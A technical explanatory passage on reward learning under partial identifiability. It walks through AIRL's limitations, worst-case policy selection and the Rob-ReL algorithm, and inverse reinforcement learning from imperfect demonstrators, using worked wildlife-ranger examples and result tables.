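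Later tests also cast doubt on whether training reaches the optimum that the theorem assumes. In the maze experiments by Gleave and colleagues described earlier, a new policy trained from scratch on AIRL's state-only reward did badly even in the unchanged maze. Fu and colleagues had warned of this problem in their appendix. As the policy improves, the reward can lose accuracy in places that only earlier versions visited and become accurate only where the latest one goes. They kept recordings from the previous 20 rounds of training to reduce this effect, but that evidently isn't always enough.

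### Choosing for the worst reward in the set

AIRL returns one reward and relies on conditions that an engineer often can't check. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole feasible set instead and ask how badly each possible decision could turn out. When the decision is which policy to use in a new environment, they choose

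the policy π that minimises max over r in the feasible set of [J*(r) − J^π(r)]

where J^π(r) is the return of π in the new environment if r is the true reward, and J*(r) is the highest return possible there. The expression in brackets is the loss from choosing π when r is true. They call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence. If it is too high, the engineer needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

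Suppose the rangers in the wildlife reserve have always patrolled the waterhole, and a flood now closes the road to it. They can still reach the grove, the ridge or a lookout between them, which the old patrols don't help to rank. Suppose other evidence leaves two candidate rewards, one that values the grove and one that values the ridge:

| Choice | Value if the grove matters | Value if the ridge matters | Worst-case loss |
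|---|---|---|---|
| Grove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ridge | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip between grove and ridge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lookout | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The lookout is the safest choice, although it isn't the best site under either reward. An ordinary IRL method would return one of the two rewards, and the rangers would go to the grove or the ridge without any warning that they might get no value. If the lookout were worth only 0.5, the coin flip would be just as safe.

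Before the flood, the rangers didn't need this calculation. Copying an optimal demonstrator loses nothing under any reward in the feasible set. Optimising a reward picked from the set can still go badly wrong, because the set includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal.

Lazzati and Metelli contrast their approach with an earlier one by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and others, which tests whether every candidate reward in the set leads to the same decision. That test can reject evidence that is good enough in practice. Suppose one candidate gives two actions values of 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.9 and 1. The best action differs between the candidates, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that an equal mixture of the two actions would be even safer. It would lose 0.5 under the first candidate. The safest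 mixture takes the first action 91% of the time and loses at most 0.091.

### How Rob-ReL works

Finding the safest policy can be a hard optimisation problem, and Lazzati and Metelli don't give a general algorithm for it. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, addresses the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another, according to someone whose reward is unknown. The evidence can come from several environments and can include demonstrations that are at most a stated amount worse than optimal, comparisons between two recorded runs, and comparisons between two policies.

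1. Estimate from recordings how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. Explore the environments where the demonstrations took place to estimate their transition probabilities.
2. Among all rewards that fit the evidence, find the smallest difference m and the largest difference M between the returns of the two policies.
3. Return the midpoint (M + m)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as its worst-case error.

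Both searches in step 2 are convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a local optimum. It alternates between adjusting the reward to make the difference smaller (or larger) and increasing the penalty for contradicting any evidence the reward conflicts with.

With high probability, the estimate is wrong by at most the uninformativeness plus a tolerance the user chooses. The number of recordings sufficient for this guarantee grows with the fifth power of the length of a run and the inverse square of the tolerance. Doubling the length therefore multiplies this number by 32, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by four.

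The guarantee also requires that some reward satisfy every constraint from the evidence by a positive margin. It therefore doesn't apply under the standard IRL assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal, because no reward can make a policy better than optimal. If the demonstrator may be up to 0.01 worse than optimal, the margin is at most 0.01, and the required number of recordings grows with the inverse square of the margin.

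Lazzati and Metelli illustrate Rob-ReL on a simulated road with three lanes, where a driver can pass a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. A person called Alice values the three objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. With one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three comparisons of runs, the results were:

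| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Smallest difference that fits the evidence | −0.62 |
| Largest difference that fits the evidence | 1.02 |
| Estimate | 0.20 |
| Worst-case error of the estimate | 0.82 |
| Actual error | 0.19 |

Someone who picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Using the midpoint of the range as the estimate always halves the worst-case error, so the experiment wasn't needed to establish that. The more useful result is that the range includes negative numbers, which means the evidence doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. An ordinary method that returned one number would have hidden this. The researchers gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities, so the experiment doesn't test how well it works with limited recordings.

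### Shrinking the set with imperfect demonstrators

More evidence makes a cautious choice less costly, and it doesn't have to come from experts. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use demonstrators who each come with a limit t on how far their behaviour may fall short of optimal. A reward r stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator,

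best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ t.

Suppose a ranger in the flooded reserve spends 60% of the time at the grove and 40% at the lookout, and the ranger's return is assumed to be at most 0.3 below the best possible. If the grove matters, this patrol earns 0.88, which is 0.12 below the best. If the ridge matters, it earns only 0.28, which is 0.72 below. This rules out the second candidate reward, so the safest choice changes from the lookout to the grove. The patrols reveal the best site even though they aren't optimal under either reward.

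Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set. To compare limits across problems, they scale the reward so that its values are non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, and they use the discounted average reward per step as the return. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited Z pairs and the new one spends a share q of its time on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below q/Z.

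The reason is that the old set may contain a reward that assigns 1/Z to every pair the earlier demonstrators visited and zero to all others. Under this reward, all the earlier demonstrators are optimal, but the new one falls short by q/Z. If the earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs (Z = 100) and the new one spends 30% of the time on other pairs (q = 0.3), the shortfall is 0.003, so any limit below that is enough.

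Two further theorems bound how badly the best policy can score under any reward that remains. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The other needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to put at least one demonstrator over the limit on its shortfall. The limits must therefore be close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls, since a very loose limit excludes hardly any rewards.

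Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20×20 grid with 20 shortcuts. They measured how far the best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more shortcut | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different shortcut | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

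The second row is more interesting because no demonstrator knew more than one shortcut. Maximum entropy IRL barely improved, since it fits the average behaviour of demonstrators who mostly miss the shortcuts. In a test with a language model, each demonstrator could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the new method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

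A low number in the table doesn't mean that the recovered reward is useful. A reward that is the same everywhere would score a perfect 0, because it makes every policy optimal, including the best one. To avoid such rewards, Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. The maximum entropy method didn't use this baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from shrinking the set.

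Their theorems also concern a single environment. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would return only what an observer could learn from an optimal demonstrator in that environment. As in the example of the rangers at the waterhole, this can reveal little about another environment. Demonstrations from several environments would help more, and Rob-ReL can already combine them.

### The price of caution

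If the feasible set is too large, worst-case choice is not useful. Suppose the rangers know only that the waterhole was best, and the grove, ridge and lookout could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The safest plan is to visit the three sites equally often, with a possible loss of 0.67. This result correctly reflects how little relevant evidence the old patrols contain, but the rangers could have chosen at random without the calculation.

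Worst-case choice also ignores how likely each reward is. Suppose there are again two candidates, and the rangers are 95% sure that the grove is the one that matters. Going to the grove loses 0.05 on average and going to the lookout loses 0.3, but worst-case choice still picks the lookout. The lookout has the lower average loss only if each candidate has a probability of at least 30%. A single unlikely reward can therefore determine the decision just because nobody has ruled it out.

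Bayesian IRL avoids this by minimising the average loss, but it needs a probability for every reward. Lazzati and Metelli assume that these probabilities are unavailable. They cite work by Daniel Brown and others that uses probabilities but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Minimising the average loss may be good enough for choosing between two patrol routes. If a serious accident is possible, caution may be worth the extra loss.

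### When the true reward is outside the set

All these guarantees assume that the true reward is in the feasible set. If the ridge is what matters, the ranger who mostly visits the grove falls short by 0.72, and the stated limit of 0.3 is wrong. The observer therefore removes the true reward from the feasible set, sends everyone to the grove and calculates a worst-case loss of 0, when the actual loss is 1. Without the extra evidence, the observer would have chosen the lookout and lost 0.3.

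Contradictory evidence can reveal such a mistake. If a second ranger with the same limit spends 70% of the time at the ridge and 30% at the lookout, the two rangers' behavior together rules out both candidate rewards. Some assumption must then be wrong, though this doesn't show which one. If a candidate reward remains, the mistake can go unnoticed.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are often unknown, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually, while checking how well the results work and whether any reward still fits. This is risky if the observer has no independent way to check the results. With only the first ranger's patrols, the candidate that favours the ridge stops fitting as soon as the limit falls below 0.72, while the one that favours the grove fits until the limit reaches 0.12. Between these limits, one reward still fits perfectly, so the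 observer can't tell whether the true one has been ruled out.

Lazzati and Metelli describe the same trade-off for behavioural models. Assuming that a demonstrator is optimal, rather than only near-optimal, gives a smaller set. This lowers the calculated worst-case loss but raises the unmeasured risk that the assumption is false. They recommend collecting more evidence where possible, and making stronger assumptions only if they are realistic.

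The observer must also know which options the demonstrator had. Skalse and Abate cite a 2020 study by Freedman and colleagues, which found that mistakes about this can be catastrophic. Suppose the first ranger has a limit of 0.5 and couldn't reach the ridge because a landslide had blocked the path. If the ridge matters, the ranger could have earned at most 0.7, by staying at the lookout, so the real shortfall is 0.42 and the candidate should remain. An observer who doesn't know about the landslide calculates 0.72 and rejects the candidate.
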